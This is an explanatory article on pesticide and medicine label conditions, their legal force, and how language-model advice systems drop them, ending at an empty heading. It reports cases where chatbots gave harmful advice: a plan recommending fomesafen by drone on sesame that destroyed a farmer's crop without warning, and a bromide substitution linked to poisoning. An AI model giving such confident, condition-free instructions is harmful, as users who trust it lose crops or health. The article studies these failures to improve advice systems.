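# Keeping Label Conditions Attached to AI-Generated Instructions for Pesticides and Medicines

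## What label conditions are and how the law enforces them

Pesticides and medicines come with a label, a text approved by a regulator that sets out how people may use the product. Much of that text consists of conditions of use: limits on dose, place, timing and frequency, and rules on who may use the product and with what protective equipment. People who ask what to do with a product mostly want to hear the action, and a neighbour, shop assistant or advice system can give it correctly but leave out the conditions. An advice system is software that answers a person's question about what to do. Today it is usually built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

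The instruction "spray the tomatoes with this" gives an action, a crop and a product. The US label of an insecticide for commercial tomato growers would typically add the entries below. The product and its figures are invented, but these kinds of entry are common on real labels.

| Condition | What it limits | Example label |
|---|---|---|
| Site | The crop, building, animal or area | Outdoor tomatoes |
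| Rate | Amount of product per unit of area | At most 1 pint per acre |
| Yearly maximum | Total over all applications | 4 pints per acre |
| Interval between applications | How soon the grower may spray again | At least 7 days |
| Pre-harvest interval | Time from the last spray to picking | At least 3 days |
| Restricted-entry interval | Time before people may enter without protection | 12 hours |
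| Distance from water | Unsprayed strip beside streams and ponds | 25 feet |
| Equipment | Sprayer and protective clothing | Ground sprayer only; gloves and long sleeves |

The entries interact. At the full rate, four sprays use up the year's allowance, so a fifth breaks the label even if the grower gets everything else about it right. A grower who sprays every seven days and waits three days before picking has about four days a week left for the harvest. (A home-garden product usually has no restricted-entry interval in hours. Its label has the gardener keep children and pets away until the spray has dried.)

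Some statements on a label are requirements and others are advice, depending on how they are worded. *Label Review Training*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pesticides, describes a label that used "recommended" for something its writers meant as a requirement, which led to damage to 1,900 acres of crops. It also describes a state review of incident data, which concluded that badly placed ventilation precautions had contributed to 173 cases of human exposure. These are individual cases and don't indicate how often such problems occur, but they show that users can go wrong even with the complete label.

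The equivalent of the tomato instruction for medicines is "take two of these for the headache." If the tablets contain acetaminophen (paracetamol), a US label also states how many hours to wait before the next dose, the most tablets to take in a day, the ages for which the dose is right, and after how many days to see a doctor. A Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule, *Organ-Specific Warnings; Internal Analgesic, Antipyretic, and Antirheumatic Drug Products*, also requires a warning about liver injury on acetaminophen and one about stomach bleeding on the group of painkillers that includes ibuprofen. Many cold remedies also contain acetaminophen, so a person with a cold who takes correct doses of two products can overdose and risk liver injury.

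### Why the limits are part of the approval

EPA registers a pesticide (licenses its sale) after reviewing data on its effects on health and the environment. According to EPA's *Introduction to Pesticide Labels*, the label translates the results of that review into conditions on who may use the product, where, how, how much and how often. The label sets these conditions because harm depends both on how poisonous a substance is and on how much of it reaches someone, which depends on how people use it.

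Residues on food are the clearest example of how approval depends on label conditions. Companies measure residues in field trials that treat the crop at the highest rate on the proposed label and harvest it after the shortest permitted wait. EPA uses those trials to set a tolerance, the most residue that may legally remain on the crop, and checks that people's total intake stays within a safe level. The trials don't cover a crop picked after one day instead of three. Regulators build in safety margins, so one tomato picked early will probably hurt nobody, but nobody has assessed that use and the approval does not cover it. According to University of Maryland Extension's *Pesticide Safety*, a manual for growers, if the residue exceeds the tolerance, the grower cannot sell the crop and the authorities may seize and destroy it.

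The manual also states that EPA's decision to register a product rests partly on the expectation that applicators will follow the directions, restrictions and precautions. If an assessment finds too much risk, EPA can lower the application rate, lengthen the restricted-entry interval, forbid spraying while the crop is in bloom, or require an unsprayed strip beside water. A small sip of the weedkiller paraquat can kill, and there is no known antidote, but it remains on the US market under such restrictions. Only certified applicators may handle it, and they must repeat an approved training course every three years. New packaging lets the liquid pass only into approved application equipment.

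A reader cannot always tell from the front of the package why a condition exists. US labels carry a signal word (DANGER, WARNING or CAUTION, from most to least severe) that grades short-term toxicity. The atrazine product in the Maryland manual bears only CAUTION, yet it is a restricted use pesticide, which only certified applicators and people under their direct supervision may apply. EPA restricted it because of the risk to ground and surface water, which the signal word does not measure.

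### From truthful contents to binding directions

The first federal label laws in the United States concerned the contents of the package, not the conditions of use. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned false or misleading statements about a drug's identity and ingredients and made manufacturers declare certain substances, including alcohol, opium and cocaine, but it did not require them to print directions.

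The U.S. Congress regulated pesticides four years later, with *An Act For preventing the manufacture, sale, or transportation* (1910) of adulterated or misbranded insecticides, known as the Insecticide Act. It was a response to brands so weak that they did nothing and others so strong that they damaged the crop, according to *Pesticide Problems, Part I*, a legislative history from the University of Illinois (Hockenberry, Coppess and Endres, 2026). The Act set standards of purity. Paris green, an arsenic compound, had to contain at least 50 percent arsenious oxide, and lead arsenate could be at most half water. The Act also banned false labels and required most products containing arsenic to state how much. Directions for use were again optional. The Act let officials turn away imports that endangered public health, a small exception to the history's claim that pesticide law first recognized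 danger to human health in 1947.

The law required directions for medicines before it required them for pesticides. In 1937 a liquid sulfa drug made with a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred Americans, and Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the next year. Under the Act, a drug is misbranded, and therefore illegal to sell, unless its labeling has adequate directions for use and adequate warnings against unsafe doses, unsafe durations, and use by people it could harm.

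Pesticide law took the same step in 1947 with the U.S. Congress's *Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act* (FIFRA). The act required labels to carry directions that were "necessary and if complied with adequate for the protection of the public", plus any warning needed to prevent injury to people, animals and plants. Manufacturers also had to register each product with the Department of Agriculture. If the department objected but the manufacturer insisted, the department had to register the product anyway, "under protest", and warn the manufacturer in writing. Congress ended registration under protest in 1964.

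For some medicines, no written directions are enough for a layperson to judge when and how to take them. The Durham-Humphrey Amendment of 1951 therefore split drugs into two classes by statute. Drugs that are unsafe without a licensed practitioner's supervision require a prescription, and the pharmacy's label carries the prescriber's directions. All other drugs must come with directions sufficient for a person acting alone. Most of the medicine examples in this field concern nonprescription products because their labels must give users all the guidance they need.

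Up to this point, a pesticide label bound only the people who made and sold the product. The 1947 list of prohibited acts includes selling an unregistered or misbranded pesticide and defacing a label, but not spraying too much. A court case from the spring of 1972 exposed this weakness. *Stearns Electric Paste Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Stevens, 1972) concerned a phosphorus paste for killing rats and roaches, sold for home use since 1878, whose registrations EPA had cancelled in January 1971 because it considered the paste too poisonous for the home. The court held that a product is not misbranded if it does no harm when people follow the directions, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Stearns Elec. Paste Co. v. EPA* (1972). The law therefore judged a label by what would happen if everyone followed it, even though FIFRA did not require users to do so.

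Congress closed the gap in October 1972 with *Public Law 92-516*, which rewrote FIFRA. Section 12 of the law makes it unlawful for any person "to use any registered pesticide in a manner inconsistent with ..." This applies to home gardeners as well as contractors, though EPA may respond to minor violations with a written warning. The law also introduced restricted use pesticides and the certification of applicators. Every registered product now has a sentence on its label stating the offence, which people in the trade shorten to "the label is the law."

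Hockenberry and colleagues criticize this development, arguing that the label became a shield for manufacturers, who can blame any injury on a farmer's failure to follow it. They see confirmation in *Monsanto v. Durnell*, the June 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court held that FIFRA bars claims against a manufacturer for leaving a warning off the label. But the statute also constrains manufacturers. Inadequate directions still make a product illegal to sell, and under the U.S. Code's *Title 7—Agriculture*, which now contains FIFRA, the government can seize a pesticide that causes unreasonable harm even when people use it as directed. Hockenberry and colleagues are right, though, that since 1972 the person applying the pesticide has had the duty to know and follow the label's conditions.

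The last step was to make labels easier to read. The drug law and the pesticide law had long required label text that an ordinary person was likely to read and understand, but FDA decided that nonprescription medicines needed more specific rules. FDA's *Over-The-Counter Human Drugs; Labeling Requirements* (1999) created the Drug Facts panel, with fixed headings in a fixed order: active ingredients and their purpose, uses, warnings, directions, other information, and inactive ingredients. FDA had first shown old-style and new-style labels to 1,202 people in eight shopping malls. The new format was quicker to read and easier to understand, and the old one did not do better in any condition. A second study, of 904 people, found no significant preference between putting warnings first and putting directions first. FDA based the order on the decisions a buyer has to make, starting with what the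 product is and what it is for. Both studies measured reading and choosing in a mall, not what people swallow at home.

### What "inconsistent with its labeling" means

The offence depends on two terms, "label" and the broader "labeling". The U.S. Code defines the label as the text on or attached to the product or its container. Labeling also includes whatever accompanies the product and whatever the label refers to, except current official publications of bodies such as EPA and state agricultural colleges. University of Maryland Extension counts web pages cited on the label as labeling, including pages reached through a printed QR code. A grower can therefore follow every word on the container and still break a condition in an online bulletin. A label downloaded from a database is usually only a specimen, and the binding text is the one that came with the container.

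The other term is "inconsistent". The 1972 Act left it undefined. Congress supplied a definition in 1978, as section 2(ee) of FIFRA, and amended it in 1988. Inconsistent use is any use that the labeling does not permit, with these exceptions:

- a lower dose, concentration or frequency than the labeling specifies, unless the labeling specifically prohibits departing from it;
- a pest that the labeling does not list, provided the crop, animal or site is listed, unless EPA has required a restriction to the listed pests after finding that other uses would cause unreasonable harm;
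- a method of application that the labeling does not prohibit, unless it limits users to the methods it specifies;
- mixing with fertilizer, where the labeling does not prohibit the mixture;
- use under an experimental permit, an emergency exemption or a state's own registration for a local need;
- any other use that EPA determines to be consistent with the purposes of the Act.

A further sentence deals with dilution in farming and forestry.

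Under these rules, a grower using the invented tomato product may apply half a pint per acre or spray a caterpillar that the label does not list. Applying a pint and a half per acre is unlawful, and so is spraying any amount on peppers, because the label does not list them as a site. The grower may spray every fourteen days but not every five, because a shorter interval means a higher frequency. The maximum amount is therefore binding, but a minimum amount may not be. For waiting times, the minimum is binding, and no exception lets a grower shorten the three days before harvest.

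The exceptions for dose and frequency assume that less pesticide means less exposure. That reasoning fits the exception for methods poorly, because a different way of spraying can put more product into the air or onto the worker. Labels therefore name prohibited methods or restrict the user to listed ones. On the example label, the word "only" after "ground sprayer" restricts the user to that method. Without it, and with no other prohibition on the label, the third exception would cover spraying from an aircraft.

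Secondary sources often leave out these distinctions. University of Maryland Extension warns growers that using a pesticide "in any manner not explicitly authorized by the label" violates federal law. That can serve as a working rule for a cautious farm, but it is too broad as a statement of the law. An advice system that relied on it would wrongly classify applying half a pint or treating the unlisted caterpillar as illegal. Lawful use can still be poor practice, since a weak dose may fail and leave the more resistant insects to breed. States may also set stricter rules than the federal ones.

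### Medicines, and the European rules

The drug law contains no equivalent of the user offence. Its labeling rules bind the companies that make and sell the product. An adult who takes three tablets where the label allows two breaks no labeling law, whatever the third tablet does to the liver. Doctors may prescribe a drug for a condition, an age group or a dose outside the approved labeling. This is off-label use, and much of it is accepted practice, though the manufacturer generally may not promote it. (Laws on controlled substances such as opioids are a separate matter.)

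Recommending an insecticide at double the label rate is therefore recommending an offence. Double the labelled dose of a medicine may be dangerous, or it may be what the patient's doctor prescribed, and it is impossible to tell which from the label alone. Label conditions matter for safety in both cases, but an advice system can treat the label as the outer limit of what the user may do only for pesticides.

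European Union law makes a similar distinction between pesticides and medicines. Regulation 1107/2009, on plant protection products, requires users to comply with the label conditions, which include, where they apply, the maximum dose per hectare, the maximum number of applications a year and the wait before harvest. The EU approves active ingredients while member states authorise the finished products, so the conditions for one brand can differ between France and Poland. Regulation 528/2012 puts a similar duty on users of biocides such as rat poison. For medicines, Directive 2001/83/EC requires the company to supply a leaflet with prescribed contents in a prescribed order, and requires consultation with patients to make sure it is clear. The directive creates no offence for a patient who ignores the leaflet, and it leaves off-label prescribing to doctors and national law.

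### How a language model produces an answer

A large language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. For example, after "wait three days before", "harvest" and "picking" would get high probabilities and "Tuesday" a low one. The software selects a token, usually one of the more probable ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it selects a special token that ends the answer.

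The model computes the probabilities using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these by training the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. They then train it further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it responds to questions instead of just continuing text. Many current systems also generate intermediate steps before the answer, or run a search and add the pages they find to the text, but they still generate the answer one token at a time.

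If the model's input does not include the label, any rate in its answer comes from patterns in the training text, which may have included an older label, a different strength of the same brand, or a gardening forum. If the input does include the label, a good model will usually copy the rate correctly. Developers can instruct or train a model to include the conditions as well, but the basic procedure has no step that checks the answer against a list of required conditions. "Spray the tomatoes with one pint per acre" reads like a complete answer, so the model can be very likely to stop there without mentioning the pre-harvest interval.

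## Where conditions are lost between the label and the answer

Reflex is a weedkiller that American farmers use on beans and a few other crops. Its active ingredient, fomesafen, kills broadleaf weeds but also many broadleaf crops. The *Reflex NY Supplemental Label* limits snap bean growers to 1.5 pints per acre in a year. They must also stay within the maximum given on a separate regional map, and in four of its regions they may treat a field only once every two years.

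Suppose a bean grower in New York asks an advice system about Reflex. The table shows six points at which a label condition can be lost, with a made-up example answer for each.

| Point of loss | What the grower might read | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old or foreign label in the source | "Reflex is also approved for your cucumbers." | That comes from the Canadian label |
| Document split into passages | "Use 1.5 pints per acre." | The regional maximum is on a map that the search did not return |
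| Knowledge of another product | "Flexstar has the same active ingredient, so you can use that." | Flexstar is for soybeans only |
| Summarising | "Reflex is safe and effective on snap beans." | The rate, region and frequency are gone |
| A fact nobody asked for | "Yes, you can spray this week." | The field had Reflex last summer |
| A condition from earlier in the conversation | "For 12 acres you need 18 pints." | Ten messages earlier, the system gave a regional limit of 1.25 pints per acre |

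None of these answers looks unfinished, so the grower has no reason to ask for the rest.

### Before the model writes

A search for the Reflex label can return several genuine labels. EPA's *Reflex Herbicide* (2006), which is still on the agency's server, covers cotton, dry beans, snap beans and soybeans. EPA's *Reflex Herbicide* (2024) adds potatoes and edamame. The manufacturer's Canadian label, Syngenta's *REFLEX Liquid Herbicide* (2025), covers peas, cucumbers and strawberries but not cotton, and it limits the crops to certain parts of the country. A system that relied on the 2006 label would tell a potato grower not to use Reflex, which would deprive the grower of a useful product but harm nobody. A system that relied on the Canadian label could instead tell a grower that a prohibited use is allowed.

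Label revisions can remove uses as well as add them. EPA (2011) accepted a label for another herbicide, Spartan 4F, that removed succulent beans and limited use on lima beans to Tennessee. The manufacturer could keep shipping the product with the old label for up to 18 months, so containers with different conditions could be on sale at the same time. Even the newest label in a database can therefore differ from the binding label on a user's container. EPA (2024) later accepted revised Spartan 4F directions for tomatoes and strawberries, along with new measures to reduce the product's risks.

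A model that answers without a label also mixes information from different periods and places, and its answer has no date to check. UC Weed Science's *Be Wary of Relying on Chat GPT for Agricultural Questions* describes an informal test from 2024. When asked which insecticides were registered against armyworms in California's water-seeded rice, ChatGPT named six. Rice growers there used only one of them. The others were not used in California, not used for armyworms or no longer on the market. That model is long out of date, but missing details do not explain its errors, because the question named the state, the crop and the pest.

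Many advice systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches passages from a document collection and the model writes its answer from them. Developers usually cut the documents into passages of a few hundred words. The software converts each passage and the user's question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then gives the model the few passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The question "How much Reflex on snap beans?" closely matches the passage with the snap bean limit but poorly matches a regional map, which may be a picture with no searchable text. The New York label mentions the map in the same sentence as the 1.5 pints, so an answer based on that passage could at least mention that a regional limit exists, but it could not give the figure.

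Some conditions are even further from the text they limit. Syngenta's label for *Fusilade DX*, a weedkiller for grasses, prohibits all sale and use in Nassau and Suffolk counties, New York. The ban is at the top of the label, apart from the directions for each crop. A question about a crop and a weed has little in common with the ban's wording, so the answer could leave out the ban and get the crop, rate and timing right for someone who isn't allowed to use the product.

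An AI can also confuse products with the same active ingredient, because much of what people write about one is true of the other. Syngenta sells both Reflex, which contains 2 pounds of fomesafen per gallon, and Flexstar, which contains 1.88. The 6 percent difference is small enough that their rates look interchangeable, but the Flexstar label covers only one crop, while the 2024 Reflex label covers six. It is also wrong to treat the two products as unrelated, because the regional maximum for Reflex extends to other products containing fomesafen. When a grower mixes two products in one tank, the most restrictive label applies to the whole mixture, so an answer drawn from one label can miss a condition on the other.

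### When the model summarises

Even if the model's input contains the whole label, the answer has to be shorter, and the model may keep the action and cut the condition. The most detailed evidence for this comes from summaries of scientific research. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The originals were 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, and 100 full articles on clinical studies.

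Two researchers coded the claims about results in each text. They looked for three features:

- a statement about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective";
- the present tense, where a study would report in the past tense what happened to its participants;
- a recommendation to do something.

A text counted as having a generalized conclusion if it had at least one such feature. A third researcher, who did not know where the summaries came from, coded 100 texts independently. Agreement was high, between 0.79 and 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

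Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalized conclusion. The next table shows how many of each model's 100 summaries of these abstracts had one. The first count is for a plain request for a summary. Some models were also tested with an added instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies, and the second count is for those summaries.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
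| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | |

Across all the abstracts and models, the odds of a generalized conclusion were about twice as high in the summaries as in the originals. Peters and Chin-Yee stress that the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original texts. That is a little generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because its figure of 40 is almost the same as ChatGPT-4.5's 41, which was just high enough to differ significantly.

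The models' summaries of the 100 full articles were also compared with expert summaries of the same articles published in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for physicians. The expert summaries did not generalize significantly more than the articles did. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the expert ones (95 percent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", but this is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If 20 percent of the expert summaries had a generalized conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models at about 55 percent, less than three times as high.

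Asking for accuracy raised the odds of a generalized conclusion by a factor of 1.9. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who are told not to think of a pink elephant, though they did not test that explanation. This finding is less certain than the main one because the confidence interval runs from 1.11 to 3.26, the researchers tried only one wording, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. A prompt to work step by step made no significant difference. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 76 percent lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Temperature controls how often the software picks a less probable token, and at 0 it practically always picks the most probable one. People who use a chatbot through its ordinary app usually cannot change this setting.

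One of the paper's examples resembles a label. A trial found that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, at 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week improved blood sugar control through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's output described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, but omitted the dose, frequency and duration.

However, the coding did not count such omissions, so a summary that dropped the dose but kept to the past tense and to the trial's participants would have passed. Two of the three features also don't apply to labels, because label directions already use the present tense and tell people what to do. The third, the shift from a limited statement to a blanket one, does apply, and it was the most frequent change in the study. The human comparison applies less well, because a gardener's alternative to a chatbot is a shop assistant or a neighbour,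 not a specialist writing for doctors.

The percentages are also old, since the newest models in the study date from early 2025, several generations before those in use in late 2026. Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse, but among OpenAI's models the count rises from 34 to 65 and then falls to 41. They note that ChatGPT-4.5 was still a preview version. The trend is too inconsistent to predict whether current models do better or worse, and tests on actual labels are a better guide to how often these models drop a condition.

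### During the conversation

Whether the bean grower may spray depends on the region and on what the field received last year. The question "can I use Reflex on my snap beans?" contains neither fact. A model can ask for them, but it can also answer without them. A single figure or a plain yes, where the label has several possibilities, is a sign that conditions were lost. A parent who asks how much of a painkiller to give a child may likewise get one dose, although the right dose depends on the child's weight.

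Other facts and conditions come up in the conversation but are later lost. The software normally sends the earlier messages back to the model each time the user writes. When the conversation outgrows the amount of text the system can process, the software cuts the oldest messages or replaces them with a summary, which can omit qualifiers. A condition can also have no effect even though it is still in the input. For example, the model may treat "So how much for 12 acres?" as plain arithmetic, multiply 12 by 1.5, and answer 18. The grower could scroll back and notice the contradiction, but is more likely to spray using the latest figure.

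### The sesame field in Chuzhou

In July 2026 a farmer in Chuzhou, in China's Anhui province, sprayed 150 mu (10 hectares) of sesame with a mixture that a chatbot had recommended, and lost the crop. The fullest account is 凤凰网安徽's *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), a Chinese news site's copy of a report by the news service Litchi News. The farmer, a 67-year-old named Wu, had used the chatbot for more than a year. He doubted its advice at first, but came to follow it completely because its answers had been good.

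The reporter read Wu's chat log. On July 10 the chatbot produced a plan, described as complete, for controlling weeds and insects on sesame by drone. It recommended two herbicides, haloxyfop-P-methyl (高效氟吡甲禾灵) and fomesafen (氟磺胺草醚), and two insecticides, thiamethoxam and emamectin benzoate. Wu said the seedlings were failing the next day and died faster than the weeds. When he asked the chatbot why, its answer gave fomesafen as the cause. Later reports, including The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer’s entire sesame crop* (2026), put the loss at an estimated 150,000 yuan.

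Pesticide dealers near the farm told the reporter that fomesafen is for soybean fields and must not be sprayed on sesame. An agricultural technician said it can also be used on some other crops, but only if the farmer directs the spray at the weeds instead of covering the whole field. Similarly, an older US label for Reflex required growers to use hooded or shielded equipment when treating cotton that had already emerged (EPA, 2012). A drone sprays from above and covers both the crop and the weeds.

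So the plan seems to have broken a condition on where the product could be used and, if the technician is right, one on how it could be applied. Wu had supplied the relevant facts. According to Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds*, he asked first about his rice paddy, then about weeds and pests in the sesame, and then added that he wanted to use a drone. The plan's title mentioned both sesame and aerial spraying, but the AI failed to match those facts to the product's limits.

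We can only infer why the chatbot chose fomesafen. Haloxyfop kills grasses, so a "complete" plan also needed something for broadleaf weeds. But sesame is itself a broadleaf plant, and few herbicides kill those weeds without harming it. In *芝麻田苗后阔叶杂草除草剂筛选及安全性评价*, a Chinese screening trial, only two of 17 broadleaf herbicides, isoproturon and bentazon, were fairly safe for sesame. 刘, 赵 and colleagues (2024), in *我国芝麻田杂草防控现状及建议*, attribute poor weed control in China's sesame fields partly to a serious shortage of usable herbicides. The chatbot may have filled the gap with a soybean herbicide, or it may have copied an incorrect web page. The company's customer service said that the app had no knowledge base of its own and combined public information from the internet, and that staff would look for the source of the error.

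The Litchi News report lists the products but does not reproduce the chatbot's plan, so the rates it recommended and any conditions it included are unknown. Wu said that the chatbot gave no clear warning and that a single sentence telling him to be careful would have prevented the loss. Small print at the top of the chat said that AI output could be wrong and should be checked, but he had never noticed it. A limit on later planting would have mattered even on a suitable crop. 黑龙江省农业农村厅's *2025年春耕备耕植保工作要点*, official guidance for a colder province, tells farmers not to plant rice, maize and many other crops for a year on land that received a high dose of fomesafen.

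The many articles about the case draw on few sources. 新快报's *农户按AI给的办法喷农药，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026) carried the same story on August 1, and 潇湘晨报's *大爷听AI洒农药150亩苗一夜枯萎* (2026), published eight days later, credits the state broadcaster's news service for a short version in nearly the same words. 百姓关注's *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026) identifies the chatbot as ByteDance's Doubao, which the Litchi News report does not name. The Star reports that technicians inspected the field, but the Chinese report only quotes a technician's comment and mentions no laboratory test. Fomesafen is a plausible cause, since the dealers and the technician agree that it is dangerous to sesame. However, the chatbot's own diagnosis adds little evidence, and the New York Reflex label warns that mixtures can injure crops more than either product alone.

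Retellings of the story also got details wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese farmer kills 25 acres of crops* relied on a machine translation that turned fomesafen into "flusulfasulfaether", which is not the name of any herbicide. TechSpot then explained this as flufenacet, a different herbicide. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui* (2026) changed 150 mu into 150 acres, about six times the real area. This mistake matters little in a news story, but if an advice system confused the same units and a farmer applied a per-acre rate to each mu, the crop would get about six times the intended dose.

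### The bromide poisoning

In the second case, a man ate a chemical meant for other uses. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, describes a 60-year-old who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He became more paranoid, had hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital before he recovered. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, compared with a normal maximum of 7.3 mg. Bromide was once a common ingredient of nonprescription medicines in the United States, and doctors in the early 20th century knew bromide poisoning well.

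The laboratory result establishes the poisoning, but the rest of the account comes from the patient. He told the doctors that he had wanted to remove chloride from his diet and had replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide bought online for three months. He said he did this after reading on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride. The doctors guess that this substitution was "likely for other purposes, such as cleaning", but they had no access to the conversation and write that they will never know for certain what the chatbot told him. They inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0.

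The doctors then asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with. The answer included bromide and stated that context matters, but it had no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. According to *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide*, a repost of a news article, a journalist who tried something similar got a safer answer, which offered bromide only as a replacement in cleaning and disinfecting. Both trials show what ChatGPT could produce, but not the text the patient saw. Some press accounts missed this distinction, including Gulf News' *60-year-old follows ChatGPT salt diet tips, ends up hospitalised for 3 weeks*, which states as fact that the AI recommended sodium bromide as a salt substitute.

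In Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's terms rather than discussing the answer itself. The terms exclude diagnosis and treatment and advise against relying on ChatGPT's output as a sole source. Like the small print above Wu's chat, they are a general warning about the service, without a specific warning that sodium bromide is unsafe to eat.

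The evidence fits two accounts of how the condition was lost. ChatGPT may have offered bromide without limiting it to cleaning, in which case a complete answer might have prevented the poisoning. Or the answer may have included the limit, as it did in the journalist's trial, and the man overlooked it or decided that it did not matter. A complete answer would then not have been enough, and ChatGPT would have had a better chance of preventing the poisoning by asking him what he wanted to replace chloride in.

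## Choosing which conditions must accompany an instruction

A full pesticide label can run to dozens of pages, but someone who asks how to use the product wants a few sentences, so most of the label must be left out. If nobody decides which conditions to keep, the selection depends on whatever the language model generates each time. Developers can instead choose the conditions in advance, once for each use of each product.

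### A ranking procedure

The procedure has five steps.

1. List every condition that limits the use, including those in documents the label refers to and general bans printed far from the directions.
2. Rate the severity of the harm if a user breaks that condition and keeps all the others. Harm to neighbours, workers, crops and water counts as well as harm to the user.
3. Rate how often people break it, using misuse data where they exist.
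4. Rate whether a sensible person who had never seen the label would keep it anyway.
5. Mark the conditions without which the system may not show the instruction.

Multiplying the ratings into a single score would be simple, but a rare fatal mistake could then rank below a common mild one. It is safer to mark a condition as required if it meets any one of these tests:

- without it the instruction is wrong or unlawful, as with the site and the maximum rate of a pesticide;
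- breaking it can cause serious harm, unless practically everyone would keep it unprompted;
- breaking it causes moderate harm, or mild harm to many people, and users often break it or could not guess it.

For the invented tomato label, the instruction must include the three-day wait before harvest, because nobody could guess that the wait is three days rather than one. The yearly maximum matters only to a grower who has already sprayed several times, so the developers can require it in that situation. If the system cannot supply a required condition, such as the regional maximum for Reflex, it must withhold the rate and explain why.

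Misuse data help developers estimate how severe and how frequent misuse is, but developers can learn little from them about which conditions people would guess on their own. They can find that out cheaply by asking a few dozen people how they would use the product without its label.

### Illness from insect foggers

Some of the best data on people breaking label conditions at home concern total release foggers, or "bug bombs". These cans release all their insecticide into the room once activated, and anyone in the United States can use one without training.

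*Illnesses and Injuries Related to Total Release Foggers* (Wheeler, Kass and colleagues, 2008) reports 466 cases in eight states from 2001 to 2006. Four in five were mild. The only death was of a ten-month-old girl whose family put her to bed on the evening after three foggers had gone off in the apartment. The state classified her death only as "suspicious", meaning there was too little toxicological information to judge the cause.

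Liu, Alarcon and colleagues (2018), in *Acute Illnesses and Injuries Related to Total Release Foggers*, found 3,222 cases, four of them fatal, in ten states from 2007 to 2015. The yearly rate was 27 per 10 million people, compared with 7 in the earlier study. They attribute most of the difference to a wider search that included all the poison-centre cases from Florida, Texas and Washington.

The table gives the share of cases with each reported cause. A case could have several.

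| Reported cause | 2001–2006 | 2007–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed inside during the application | 12% | 17% |
| Came back too early | 14% | 15% |
| Could not leave before the can discharged | 23% | 11% |
| Did not air the place enough | 7% | 9% |
| Sprayed in the face or at close range | 8% | 9% |
| Used too many foggers | 10% | 6% |
| Did not warn other people | 10% | 5% |
| Used the fogger to spray one spot | 3% | 3% |
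| Set it off by accident | 11% | 2% |

Better instructions would do little about some of these causes. Both studies suggest changing the product to address cans that discharge before people can get out.

Staying inside and coming back early were about equally common. But among people who fell ill, the odds of a moderate or severe illness were 57 percent higher for those who had stayed inside and 42 percent lower for those who had come back early, probably because a short visit meant a short exposure. Using too many foggers raised the odds by 54 percent.

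In the case descriptions, many users left the room but not the home, although the label told them to leave the whole premises. An answer such as "leave the area while it works" would sound right but allow the same mistake. People who came back early often wanted to turn off a smoke alarm or fetch a pet.

The number of cans is harder to guess, because the label gives the volume one can treats and users must calculate how many they need. Wheeler and colleagues describe a California man who set off nine foggers in a home of 6,000 cubic feet. Each was designed for 5,000 cubic feet, so he needed between one and two. He came back after six hours, opened the windows because of the smell and left again. When he returned four hours later, he became ill and needed treatment in an emergency department.

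Applied to a fogger, the ranking might look like this.

| Condition | Severity | Frequency | Would users guess it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leaves the whole home | Often moderate | Very common | Many leave only the room | Required |
| Stay out two hours, then air for two more | Mostly mild | Very common | Not the times | Required |
| No more cans than the space needs | Often moderate | Fairly common | No | Required, with the number worked out |
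| Turn off pilot lights and other ignition sources | Fire or explosion | 19 of the 466 cases | Unlikely | Required |
| Do not use it to spray one spot | Unclear | Less common | Perhaps not | Only if the user plans to |

Ranking by frequency alone would put the ignition sources near the bottom. They are also easy to overlook, since a refrigerator can create the spark when it switches on automatically.

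The person who asks the question is often not the one who gets hurt. In the 388 early cases where investigators knew who had activated the fogger, only 197 of the people who fell ill had set it off themselves. In a separate case from March 2008, a woman in Washington State fell ill after a downstairs neighbour set off three foggers in a building where the ventilation system connected all the apartments. The neighbour had told some of the tenants, but not her.

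### The relabelling of 2012

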